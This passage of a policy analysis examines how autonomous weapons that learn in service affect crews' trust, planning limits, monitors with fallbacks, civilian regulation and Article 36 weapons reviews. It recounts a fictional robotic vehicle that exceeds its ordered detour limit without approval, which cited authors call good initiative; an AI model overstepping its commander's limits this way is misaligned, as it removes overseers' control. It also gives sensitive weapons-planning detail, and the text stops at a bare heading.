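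Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every model, but the new models got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the old ones had got right.

Their remedy is to penalise new mistakes during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

With λ set to 2, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as any other mistake. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with the old version with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility brought larger losses.

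A military could use this penalty in a retraining loop, where developers have old cases with known answers. A weapon learning in service would have to carry those cases. The answers could also become outdated. If the enemy starts to hide launchers in a type of lorry that used to be civilian, the penalty will keep the weapon ignoring that lorry until somebody corrects the answers.

Crews also differ in what they have learned to trust. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users, with uneven results. In one set of tests, the same method improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 72 per cent for one group of users and worsened it by 21 per cent for another. Personalised weapons would also give planners more versions to coordinate.

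More recent models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small language models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one programming test, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those.

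On multiple-choice questions, an update tended to break answers the old model was unsure about, but on the programming test the old model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers would break. A crew therefore can't assume that an updated system will still handle the cases it used to handle with high confidence. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of the questions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe produced a clear net gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

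### Would anyone notice the change?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with software that sometimes switched between two facial recognition models. The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. Yet only 49 per cent of people's judgements about whether the model had changed were correct, about what they would have achieved by chance. When the model had stayed the same, they reported a change in 62 per cent of cases.

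People also gained little from the better model. In a separate benchmark, it found 76 per cent of the true matches, compared with 54 per cent for the old model. But people using it recognised 63 per cent of the matches in their search results, compared with 56 per cent for those using the old one.

In a second study, ten regular users of the software knew they could switch between the old model and a new one, but nobody told them how the two differed. They came up with conflicting theories. Some thought the old model gave more weight to hats, and one thought it was slower, although both took the same time. A drone crew told only that its software had been updated could end up guessing in much the same way.

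Professional crews know their equipment better than these volunteers did, but they may see far fewer results. A crew may wait weeks to learn what a weapon hit, while someone comparing photographs can look at both faces at once.

### What Patriot crews knew in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The shootings are evidence that crews did not fully understand the system, even though it was not changing its own behaviour.

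On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an anti-radar missile. The British military inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world. The crew had about a minute to decide. They knew what the symbol on their screen meant, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

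On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, an officer told crews to make their launchers ready but did not order them to fire. That order would have been safe only if the system needed a separate command to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones. About half of its missile alarms could therefore have been false in this war, even if nearly all had been correct in exercises with many enemy missiles. The board found that Patriot's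 operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, and it recommended giving them more control.

The two shootings show that experience from training can mislead a crew even when the software stays the same, though two cases are too few to show how often crews misjudge their systems. If Patriot had been learning, even a crew that had carefully studied its false alarms might have found them occurring in different circumstances.

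### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies, and under-trust means relying on it less. Updates can cause both.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, measured over-trust among 280 people using a simple computer game. Participants corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, most of them could accept or reject an updated agent, knowing that it might be worse. Some watched the old and new agents play only the situation they had just corrected. When an update had made the agent worse overall, this group still accepted it 58 per cent of the time.

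People can also mistake an error for skill. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants kept relying on an AI partner after it made unexpected moves, because they thought it might know something they didn't. Others tested it on moves where the answer seemed obvious. A crew that knows its drone learns from experience has even more reason to trust a strange route, and sometimes it will be right to. Testing the drone on a few cases with known answers is better than guessing.

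A few mistakes can lead people to trust a system too little. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five predictions with misleading confidence levels reduced trust over many later interactions and made the human-AI team less effective. If the mistakes concerned one type of input, people lost trust mainly in that type. Such distrust is sensible while the fault remains, but if a weapon learns to correct the fault, its crew may keep overriding good decisions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) adds that experience of success or failure can carry over into later tasks, even very different ones.

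Some of the difficulty comes from people's beliefs about machines. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes an experiment in which all-human teams outperformed teams with an "AI" member on harder tasks and gained more from experience together. A human expert was secretly controlling the "AI", so better software alone would not remove this disadvantage.

The study closest to military work is *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a surveillance mission. Sixty people from a university each flew an aircraft alongside one controlled by software, and tried to identify targets without being hit. Six said they were reluctant to use the software's automatic mode because they didn't understand it. Seven others sent it so many commands that they neglected their own aircraft, and some became overwhelmed or failed the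 round. The software followed fixed rules, so people can trust even an unchanging system too little.

### People learn and surprise too

Commanders already rely on subordinates who learn, forget and sometimes do unexpected things. Many Western armies manage this through *mission command*, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. If a bridge is down, a lieutenant who knows why the unit has to cross the river can look for another way across.

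*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same approach could work with machines. A 2020 assessment found that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative applied only partly. Hepworth and colleagues think all of these except mutual trust can apply, with some restrictions. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander.

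They base this more optimistic view largely on a fictional story about a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 per cent detour, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves this as good initiative. If a weapon did the same, it could cross a boundary that other units were relying on, so its orders would have to separate limits it may exceed in an emergency from those it may never exceed.

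Suppose an autonomous vehicle reviews its own performance after a mission to improve its systems. The military tested and certified the vehicle in the months before that mission, but if the review changes how it chooses routes, the next mission will use a version that the military hasn't certified. Human subordinates also change after they qualify, but the methods commanders use to keep up with those changes only partly apply to machines.

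| How commanders manage people | Closest machine equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the intent of a mission | Goals and limits that software can act on | The judgement to see when a goal no longer serves its purpose |
| Shared doctrine | Rules or a list of approved actions | Assurance that learning won't change how the system applies them |
| Training together | Rehearsal with the current version | Lasting value, since the next change may make it out of date |
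| Asking a subordinate to repeat the plan | A display of the planned route, targets and risks | A reliable account of why the system chose them |
| Reviewing a mission afterwards | Logs, replays and generated explanations | Certainty that an explanation gives the real cause |
| Mutual trust | None | Loyalty, conscience and fear of punishment |

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) adapts the military practice of discussing a mission afterwards. A language model takes records of what a software agent observed and did, along with notes on how the agent works, and produces explanations for its human teammates. These could help a crew understand a change in the agent's behaviour, but a fluent explanation may still be wrong, so engineers would need to check it against replays of the mission.

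Understanding between people and machines also tends to be one-way. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that explanations may help a person learn about an AI while the AI maintains no model of the person. A good sergeant notices when a new lieutenant has misunderstood the plan and says so, but most machines would carry on without flagging the misunderstanding.

People usually change gradually and one at a time, and a commander can question them and imagine being in their place. A fleet of drones can all start behaving in the same strange way overnight. However, engineers can copy a drone's software, freeze it, run it through thousands of situations and restore last month's version, none of which is possible with a person. The comparison supports giving machines some freedom in how they carry out a task, but not managing them as if they were people.

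### Are effects enough?

At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2026, Belgium's representative said that commanders want a clear framework and demand "predictable and controllable effects" because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong. The quotation is from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He was summarising what commanders want and cited no survey.

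Taken literally, the demand concerns a weapon's effects on the world, not each step it takes. Hepworth and colleagues develop a similar idea, which they call *meaningful human command*. They contrast it with *meaningful human control*, the more familiar requirement that trained operators can supervise a predictable system and intervene in time. Under meaningful human command, people design the machine's constraints and preferences so that its decisions stay within the commander's intent, rather than trying to predict its every action.

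There are good practical arguments for this. Jamming can cut the link to an operator, and a machine that waits for permission may lose its speed advantage. Richard and colleagues found that software agents are also hard to supervise. Commanders don't forecast every step a soldier takes either.

The opposing view is that commanders must understand how a system works, because they know its effects only in conditions where it has been tested or used. A commander can better predict what a drone will do in the first snow of winter if they know whether it recognises vehicles by their shape or by the tracks they leave. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes research that separates knowing how to use a system from knowing how it works. In one study, teaching people how a music recommender worked gave them a more accurate picture of it. But other research found that persuasive explanations could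 lead people to rely on a system too much.

Interviews by Bowers and colleagues support teaching at least part of how the software works. Twenty-three participants valued knowing how the software chose its path and targets, because it helped them anticipate what it would do. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the exact formulas too complicated to use during the mission.

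How much people need to know about the system depends on their job. A planner reserving airspace can plan using its effects and limits, provided that learning cannot change the limits. An operator who may have to stop an attack needs to know the system's normal behaviour well enough to recognise when something is wrong. The commander who assigns the mission needs to know the conditions in which the forecasts no longer apply. Even Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to know what a machine can do before giving it orders, and to train with it to learn its limitations. Their proposal reduces what a commander must predict, but commanders still have to update their knowledge of the machine when it changes.

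### What a change briefing should contain

Solomon and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to show people what has changed. Some participants watched the old and new agents in the situation where the agents' results differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, this group correctly rejected it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who saw only the situation they had just corrected. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking crews whether they liked a briefing would not show whether it had helped them judge an update.

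The familiar situation still helped people recognise improvements in the case they had corrected, so a briefing should probably include both kinds of example. The evidence comes from a simple game in which the experimenters could score every outcome. With a weapon, differential testing could find the scenes in which the old and new versions act differently.

A useful briefing would contain:

- the version each unit now has, and what it has learned from since the last briefing
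- scenes in which the old and new versions act most differently, including any where the new one does worse
- habits the crew relied on that no longer hold
- the limits that have not changed, and how engineers checked them
- conditions in which nobody has tested the new version
- what the crew should now check by eye, and how to return to the old version

A briefing on the invented weapon with the moving threshold could be quite short: "The threshold has fallen from 0.80 to 0.76 since Monday. In 500 recorded scenes, the new version acted differently from the old one in nine. It attacked six launchers under netting and three farm lorries carrying long pipes, all of which the old version had ignored. It still cannot attack anything scored below 0.75. Nobody has tested it in snow. Until further notice, crews should check every long vehicle near a farm before approving an attack."

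Crews also need practice. In Bowers and colleagues' study, a third of the participants read a six-page description of the software, a third flew a practice round with it, and the rest did neither. The readers were quickest to give the dangerous work to the software, whose aircraft was better able to survive it, but eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Those who had practised were more willing to try the automatic mode, though they understood less about how the software worked. Average scores were almost the same in all three groups, so neither method clearly improved performance. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the two.

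The time a crew needs to learn each change limits how often a system can usefully change. If a crew has ten systems that each change once a week, and each change requires a 20-minute briefing and an hour of practice, the crew will spend more than 13 hours a week learning the changes. If the systems change after every engagement, a briefing may be out of date before the practice begins.

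## Which technical limits make behaviour predictable enough to plan with?

Planners can rely on a limit when something simpler than the weapon's learned software enforces it, such as a clock, a fuel tank or a short locked program. Limits on the type of target are weaker, because the weapon must recognise a target before the limit can apply. Each kind of limit leaves gaps, so planners need to combine several. The evidence comes from a NASA research aircraft, civilian regulation and calculation. No public test appears to have measured how well these limits work on a weapon that learns in combat.

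### Freezing the weapon during a mission

The simplest approach is to let a weapon learn only between missions. Before launch, technicians lock its parameters, memory and code, and compute a short digital fingerprint of them. If this matches the fingerprint of the version planners rehearsed with, they know the same version is about to fly.

Freezing a weapon's parameters guarantees that nothing it meets in flight will change how it responds later in that flight. It also gives engineers a fixed system to analyse. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used Reluplex, a program that checks neural networks mathematically, to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Such a proof applies to one set of parameters, so engineers would have to repeat it after an update.

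A frozen weapon can't adapt to a radar that changes its signal during the flight. This drawback matters little for a missile that flies for half an hour, but much more for a drone that patrols all day.

Freezing fails if technicians lock only part of what can change. Richard and colleagues describe a partial freeze for software agents, which locks the layers that take actions and lets others, such as memory, adapt. But the locked layers still read the memory, so a growing list of decoys in memory, for example, could still change which radars a drone attacks. Freezing also doesn't check what the weapon learned before technicians locked it.

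### Releasing changes in stages

A staged release deals with changes made between missions. The new version first runs in *shadow mode*, where it receives live sensor data while the old version controls the weapon, and engineers record what the new version would have done. If the recordings look good, the military gives the new version to a few units, and later to the rest.

Suppose an army has 100 air defence launchers that each engage two drones a day, and a software update has a fault that makes 1 engagement in 50 fail. If every launcher gets the update at once, the army can expect 28 failures in the first week. If only five launchers get it, the army can expect one or two, with a 76 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault that affects 1 engagement in 1,000 would have only a 7 per cent chance of appearing in those five launchers that week. Releasing updates in stages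 therefore guarantees a limit on how many weapons a bad update can reach at first, but the first stage will usually miss a rare fault.

It also takes time. If a new weapon stays at its peak for only two weeks, as Patt told Congress, a week in shadow mode and a week on five launchers would use up the whole period.

Shadow mode, in which the new version runs alongside the old one without acting, works well for a recogniser because classifying a lorry does not affect it. It works badly for a jammer because a radar reacts to the signal that the old version transmits, so engineers cannot see how it would react to the new version's signal. An enemy can also hold back a new tactic until the whole fleet has the update.

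### Bounding what learning can change

Engineers can let only certain parameters change, and limit how far and how fast they move. Take the made-up recogniser that multiplies an object's speed by 2 and its heat by 1 and raises an alarm above 6. Suppose it may now learn, but neither parameter may move by more than 0.1 from its tested value. An object with speed 3 and heat 1 scores 7. Learning can change that score by at most

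0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

The score stays between 6.6 and 7.4, so the alarm always sounds. Only objects whose scores start close to 6 could get a different result, and engineers can work out in advance which ones.

Limiting how far each parameter can move gives a guarantee that weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a recogniser multiplies each of a million inputs of size 1 by its own parameter and adds the results. If each parameter may move by 0.0001, the score could move by 100. The changes will rarely all push the score in the same direction by accident, but an enemy who supplies the data the recogniser learns from may try to make them do so.

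Tight bounds also restrict useful learning. If damage halves the effect of a bomb's fins, the controller has to double its gain to get the same turn. A controller that can raise its gain by at most 50% cannot fully compensate. Before setting the bound, engineers therefore have to decide how much damage the weapon should be able to survive.

A parameter can be dangerous even within its permitted range. The X-15's gain, for example, was dangerous near its maximum. Engineers therefore also need to know how the weapon behaves at each permitted setting.

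### A run-time monitor with a fallback

*GURU* (2026) traces run-time monitors with a fallback to the *Simplex* architecture of 2001, in which a decision module lets complex software act freely but switches to a simpler, verified fallback near the edge of the safe range. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the complex software's job. For a missile, that might mean reliably steering into an empty field, even if the fallback cannot find the target.

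A good switching rule depends on whether the fallback would still work if it took over now. Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive. The fallback levels the wings and pulls up in a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres. It needs a second to take effect, during which the drone drops 100 metres, and the pull-up costs another 134 metres. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the rule is

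switch if height above ground ≤ 100 + 134 + 50 = 284 metres

In a 10-degree dive the same calculation gives 100 metres, so the learned controller may fly much lower. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16s works on a similar principle, although it guards against pilots' mistakes rather than a learning controller's.

If the drone's speed, its pull-up and the map's accuracy are as assumed, the monitor will keep the drone from hitting the ground, whatever its controller has learned. But if a hill is 60 metres higher than the map shows, the drone will hit it even though the monitor has worked as designed.

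The limiter on NASA's F-15 monitored a controller that was learning. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it let commands change by at most 1 degree per second and had an outer boundary of 10 degrees. If a command jumped from 2 to 5 degrees, the change would reach the tail over three seconds. A command for 11 degrees would switch the aircraft back to its ordinary controller.

In the 2006 flights, loads on the ailerons stayed within design limits, but the limiter did not prevent one pilot's rolling oscillations. It checked the size and speed of commands, but a series of acceptable commands can still interact badly with the pilot's own commands. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), NASA began another project in 2009, aiming for effective, intuitive adaptive controllers that engineers could thoroughly verify.

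A fallback usually performs worse than the software it replaces, as *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) acknowledges for telecommunications networks. False alarms cause this drop in performance even when the learned controller is working properly. If a monitor switches needlessly once in 50 flight hours, about one in ten five-hour missions will have to rely on the fallback.

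A monitor can also enforce limits only on what it can measure. Height, speed and transmitted power are fairly easy to measure, but no simple instrument shows whether a lorry is carrying soldiers or vegetables. Some weapons also have no safe fallback, such as a missile already diving into a crowded city. And if every weapon carries the same monitor, they all share its faults. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

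For software agents, the monitor can be a checker that compares each proposed action with a list of rules before the agent carries it out. Richard and colleagues mention a weaker guarantee, in which an agent obeys a rule with at least a stated probability. If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying a rule each time it acts, it has a 63 per cent chance of breaking that rule at least once in 1,000 independent actions.

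### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

Commanders can also limit where a weapon operates, for how long, what it attacks and how often. Diplomats at the United Nations are discussing such limits. Limits on area and time reduce what the weapon can encounter. Suppose a loitering weapon patrols a 4-by-4-kilometre square that ten civilian lorries pass through each hour. In 30 minutes, the weapon will encounter about five lorries. If the square grows to 8 by 8 kilometres and the time to two hours, it will encounter about 80, assuming traffic is equally dense throughout.

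A cap on the number of attacks gives the firmest guarantee. A weapon that may attack twice can make at most two wrong attacks, even if it has learned to treat every lorry as a launcher. Twenty such weapons could still make 40 wrong attacks, so a commander may want a cap for the whole group, which works only if the weapons can communicate.

These limits can prevent the weapon from attacking real targets. It must ignore a launcher 500 metres outside its square, and an enemy who knows about the cap can use it up with two decoys.

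Technical limits also differ in how easily they fail. Limits on fuel and running time are harder to defeat than limits on area, because an enemy cannot add fuel to a weapon or reset its internal clock by radio, but can use false satellite signals to mislead it about its position. If those signals shift its position estimate by 3 kilometres, the permitted area shifts by 3 kilometres too. A limit on target type is weaker still if the recogniser that enforces it can learn. It is firmer if a separate locked component checks something measurable, such as the frequency of a radar signal, although civilian and military radars may use similar frequencies.

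### Forecasts that adjust as results arrive

Some behaviour is hard to limit but can be forecast within a range. *Conformal prediction* sets that range from past errors. If 90 per cent of past forecasts of a missile's arrival time were within 40 seconds, planners can expect about 90 per cent of new forecasts to be too. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that this guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. A missile that keeps learning new routes breaks this condition.

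*Adaptive conformal prediction* adjusts the range after each result. It keeps a running allowance for the share of forecasts that may miss, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the rule for updating it:

next allowance = current allowance + λ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the missile arrived outside the forecast range and 0 if inside. With a target of 10 per cent and λ set to 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next range. A correct forecast raises it by 0.5 points, which allows a narrower range. A larger λ makes the forecasts adapt faster but also makes them less stable.

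Gibbs and Candès showed in 2021 that this works in the long run without any assumption about the data. With these settings, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from 10 per cent by at most 1,900 ÷ T percentage points. After 1,000 forecasts it must lie between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent, even if the missile keeps learning and the enemy keeps changing tactics.

This does not mean that the next forecast has a 90 per cent chance of being right. A method could meet the same long-run target by forecasting "any time at all" nine times out of ten and an impossible time on the tenth. The formula also allows any number of the first 20 forecasts to be wrong.

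Misses can also come in clusters. Suppose the first 40 forecasts are all correct. The allowance has then risen to 30 per cent, so the range is much narrower than the one planners started with. If the enemy moves its guns and forces the missiles into new detours, seven forecasts in a row can fail. The next range will then include every possible arrival time, which is no help in timing a strike. An enemy could exploit this by waiting until the ranges narrow before moving its guns.

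Faster methods may shorten such a run of failures. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) says that most existing approaches adapt slowly and proposes one that revises its earlier calculations. Enforcing the long-run guarantee can also add to prediction error, and *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies by how much.

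All these methods require data on actual outcomes. A headquarters may learn within minutes when a missile arrived but wait weeks to learn whether it destroyed its target. Adaptive forecasts are therefore better suited to arrival times or fuel use over a long campaign than to the damage from a single strike.

### What two civilian regulators allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get advance approval for changes to a medical device's AI. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer's plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application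 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), though other changes may still require one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance does not itself create legal duties.

For example, a plan for software that reads heart scans might allow retraining for new brands of scanner if each version passes a stated test. It would not let the manufacturer start using the software to diagnose lung disease.

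The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about learning in flight. Its March 2024 guidance applies only to models that are frozen at approval, so a manufacturer that wants an aircraft to keep learning has no agreed way to show that this is safe. EASA also said that it would initially keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed a new edition and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and operations in which no person may be present. The announcement does not mention learning in flight. Reinforcement learning does not require it, since a controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then fly without changing further. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that the proposal also allows for "shadow operations" to gather experience. A September paper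 by EASA (2026) still described both this edition and a separate set of detailed specifications from November 2025 as proposals.

The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly separates "learned" from "learning" AI and will begin with models that don't change in use, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. Its early test case was a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. Under EASA's approach, engineers must work out which evidence still holds even when they move a frozen model to different hardware.

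For weapons, the FDA's approach fits a retraining loop. An approved plan could let developers retrain a recogniser every week to find known vehicles under new camouflage, but forbid them to add a new type of target. Changes are harder to list in advance for a weapon than for a heart scanner, because an enemy will look for something the plan left out. EASA's approach is easier to apply to a weapon during a mission, but it prevents the adaptation that may be most useful for a jammer.

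### When test evidence should expire

A military could let the test evidence for a learning weapon expire, much as riggers repack a reserve parachute after a set period even if nobody has opened it. The evidence might expire after 30 days, after eight updates, or when the weapon's decisions differ from those of the tested version in more than 2 per cent of recorded scenes, whichever comes first. The limit is eight updates because the worst-case failure rate in the earlier calculation reached 5 per cent at that point.

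Richard and colleagues recommend setting such conditions for command software and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Borrowing an idea from aviation and nuclear power, they also suggest that a measured change in behaviour could reopen the approval. They say that how large this change should be is a main unsolved problem.

They also warn that a monitor which keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow deterioration. Suppose a drone attacks 10 per cent of the vehicles it sees, and the share rises by one percentage point a week. A monitor that compares each week with the one before will only ever register a one-point change, but after half a year the drone attacks 36 per cent. The expiry condition should therefore always compare the weapon's behaviour with that of the tested version.

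Someone has to enforce the expiry date. Testers could set the conditions, and locked software in the launcher could block the launch of an expired version. An authority outside the unit should decide whether to extend the date, because a unit that needs the weapon immediately has the strongest reason to approve an extension. A military may be a weapon's customer, tester and user at once, unlike the FDA, which is independent of the companies it regulates. Auditors could at least check the extensions afterwards, as the US congressional audit office examined Patriot's software after Dhahran.

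A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to withdraw a version, but its clock still runs, so an expiry date built into the weapon would still take effect. Richard and colleagues note that damage can build up before every copy of an agent has received a correction. Expiry could disable only the learned version and restore the last version with valid evidence, so that troops are not left without a weapon in the middle of a battle.

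### Choosing limits for a learning jammer

Suppose that in the strike described earlier, the aircraft that jams enemy radars from 05:55 to 06:05 carries a jammer that can learn. The enemy may have changed its radar signals, so the commander wants the jammer to learn new waveforms in flight. But the commander doesn't want it to learn new targets, because it might then jam a civilian airport's radar.

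If a jammer identifies targets by their signals, planners cannot both forbid it to learn new targets and expect it to jam a known radar that changes its signal. The new signal matches nothing on the target list, so the jammer can jam that radar only if it is allowed to add the signal by itself, which means it is learning targets.

Planners could list places instead, for example by allowing the jammer to use learned waveforms against any radar signal from within 1 kilometre of any of three known sites. If the jammer can measure a signal's direction to within 1 degree, it could misplace the source by about 0.9 kilometres at a distance of 50 kilometres, and by 3.5 kilometres at 200. It should therefore use learned waveforms only within about 55 kilometres of a site, where the error stays below 1 kilometre. From farther away, it may use only tested waveforms against signals on its original list.

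| Part of the jammer | May it change in flight? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Yes | Approved frequencies and power only; a monitor measures the transmitted signal and switches to a tested waveform or to silence at the boundary |
| Sites it may jam | Not by learning | Three sites, which only a person can add to |
| Period of jamming | No | A clock stops transmission at 06:05 |
| Memory of what worked | Yes, for this flight | Technicians remove it after landing, and engineers test it before other jammers receive it |
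| Permission to learn | No | Expires after 30 days, or sooner if engineers change the learning software |

A frequency limit protects more receivers than a list of sites would, because a jamming signal also reaches unlisted receivers in its path. Planners should exclude the frequencies that friendly forces and civilian aircraft need from the range the jammer may use, even if this makes the jamming less effective.

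The jammer also has to try waveforms that may not work. It could do this from 05:55 to 05:57, before friendly aircraft come within the radar's range, and then keep the best one unless the radar changes again. The trials may alert the enemy, and a radar that falls silent may have been switched off rather than jammed, so the planner should base the strike on the tested waveforms, not on any improvement the jammer might find. If the tested waveforms have little chance of hiding the aircraft, the planner should choose another route.

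If a mobile radar appeared at an unlisted site, the jammer could not use a learned waveform against it until someone on the aircraft added the site, so the strike aircraft would need a way to turn back.

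## What do law and policy require when a weapon changes itself?

No treaty specifically bans weapons that learn. But the laws of war require the people who launch an attack to anticipate its effects, and most states must review new weapons before using them. If a weapon learns after its review, the review stays valid only while the weapon behaves in ways the reviewers considered. United Nations talks have produced an agreed but non-binding text on autonomous weapons, and drafters removed its references to predictability in the last days of drafting. These findings come from treaties, policies, diplomatic records and legal argument. No state appears to have published a review of a weapon that learned in service.

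### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects people in war, applies when a member state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own review method, and only a handful are publicly known to carry out reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons since before the treaty existed.

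Reviewing an autonomous weapon takes more work than reviewing a rifle. A soldier with a rifle tells fighters from civilians, but if the weapon does this itself, reviewers have to decide how well it must do it. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked for a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states tell their troops to have "reasonable certainty". Lawyers disagree about whether a machine should meet a human standard or a higher one. With a learning weapon, reviewers also need some assurance that it will keep meeting the standard after the review.

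Article 36 does not define a "new" weapon. States that conduct weapons reviews generally also review existing weapons whose behaviour has changed in a legally significant way. They presumably had in mind changes made by engineers, such as a different fuze, but the same reasoning applies when a weapon changes itself. A drone that learns to accept a new type of target could therefore become a new weapon mid-flight, with no reviewer present.

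### Optimising a weapon or modifying it

Legal scholars have proposed a way to separate learning that leaves the old review valid from learning that requires a new one. A weapon *optimises* its behaviour when it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal, and *modifies* it when the change goes further than that. The gun turret that learns how far ahead of a moving target to aim is a typical case of optimising, because it still finds and shoots targets, as its makers intended.

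However, a weapon's effects can change even if its goal stays fixed. When the turret aims further ahead of its target, its misses also land further ahead, perhaps on a school the target is about to pass. After a month of learning, the loitering weapon in the earlier damage calculation had optimised in the everyday sense, because it destroyed slightly more of its intended targets, but it was also more dangerous to civilians, because it chose the wrong target three times as often.

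The scholars deal with this by counting learning as optimising only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, the turret could improve its aim, but it would not be allowed to learn to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if doing so would help it hit more targets. The weapon would need another review if its learning created a new type of risk to civilians or increased an existing one.

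The condition makes the distinction legally sound, but somebody has to measure the risk to civilians before anyone can tell whether the weapon needs another review, and that measurement is a large part of a review. It can take a long time, since a small rise in misidentification may show only after hundreds of engagements. The word "optimise" also implies that learning improves the weapon, but a weapon that learns from false damage reports may get steadily worse at its goal.

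### Reviewing what a weapon might learn

Many lawyers favour repeating the review at intervals after fielding, because a single review before fielding is probably not enough for all but the most tightly limited weapons. For one review to be enough, reviewers would have to anticipate every situation that might change the weapon's behaviour, work out each change, and judge whether the result would still be lawful.

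Repeated reviews could defeat the purpose of Article 36, which is to stop a state from ever using an unlawful weapon. If reviewers examine in June what a drone learned in May, it may already have fought for weeks in ways that nobody approved. The same scholars therefore argue that each review must cover both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review, so that it never acts in a way that nobody has considered.

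The invented weapon with the moving threshold illustrates how short the intervals between reviews might be. Its threshold starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.01 after each reported success. Suppose reviewers approve every threshold down to 0.75. Six successes in a row would lower the threshold to 0.74, below the approved range. At two attacks a day, that could happen in three days. An army with 100 of these weapons, all learning separately, might have to review each one every three days, near the front and with lawyers and engineers who understand the software.

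If locked software keeps the threshold from moving past 0.75, a single review can cover the weapon for much longer. The proposal is therefore practical mainly when engineers have already limited what the weapon can learn. Reviewers could not list what a neural network with millions of adjustable parameters might learn within a month, so they could not complete the forward-looking part of the review.

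The direction of the change matters too. A weapon that gets better at recognising ambulances raises few legal worries, while one that learns to relax a limit on its targets raises serious ones. Some researchers are working on weapons that would report their own changes, so that users know when another review may be due. Such reports would help with changes that engineers thought to monitor, but not much if the weapon gradually became worse at recognising ambulances while learning something else.

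### Why the law depends on forecasts

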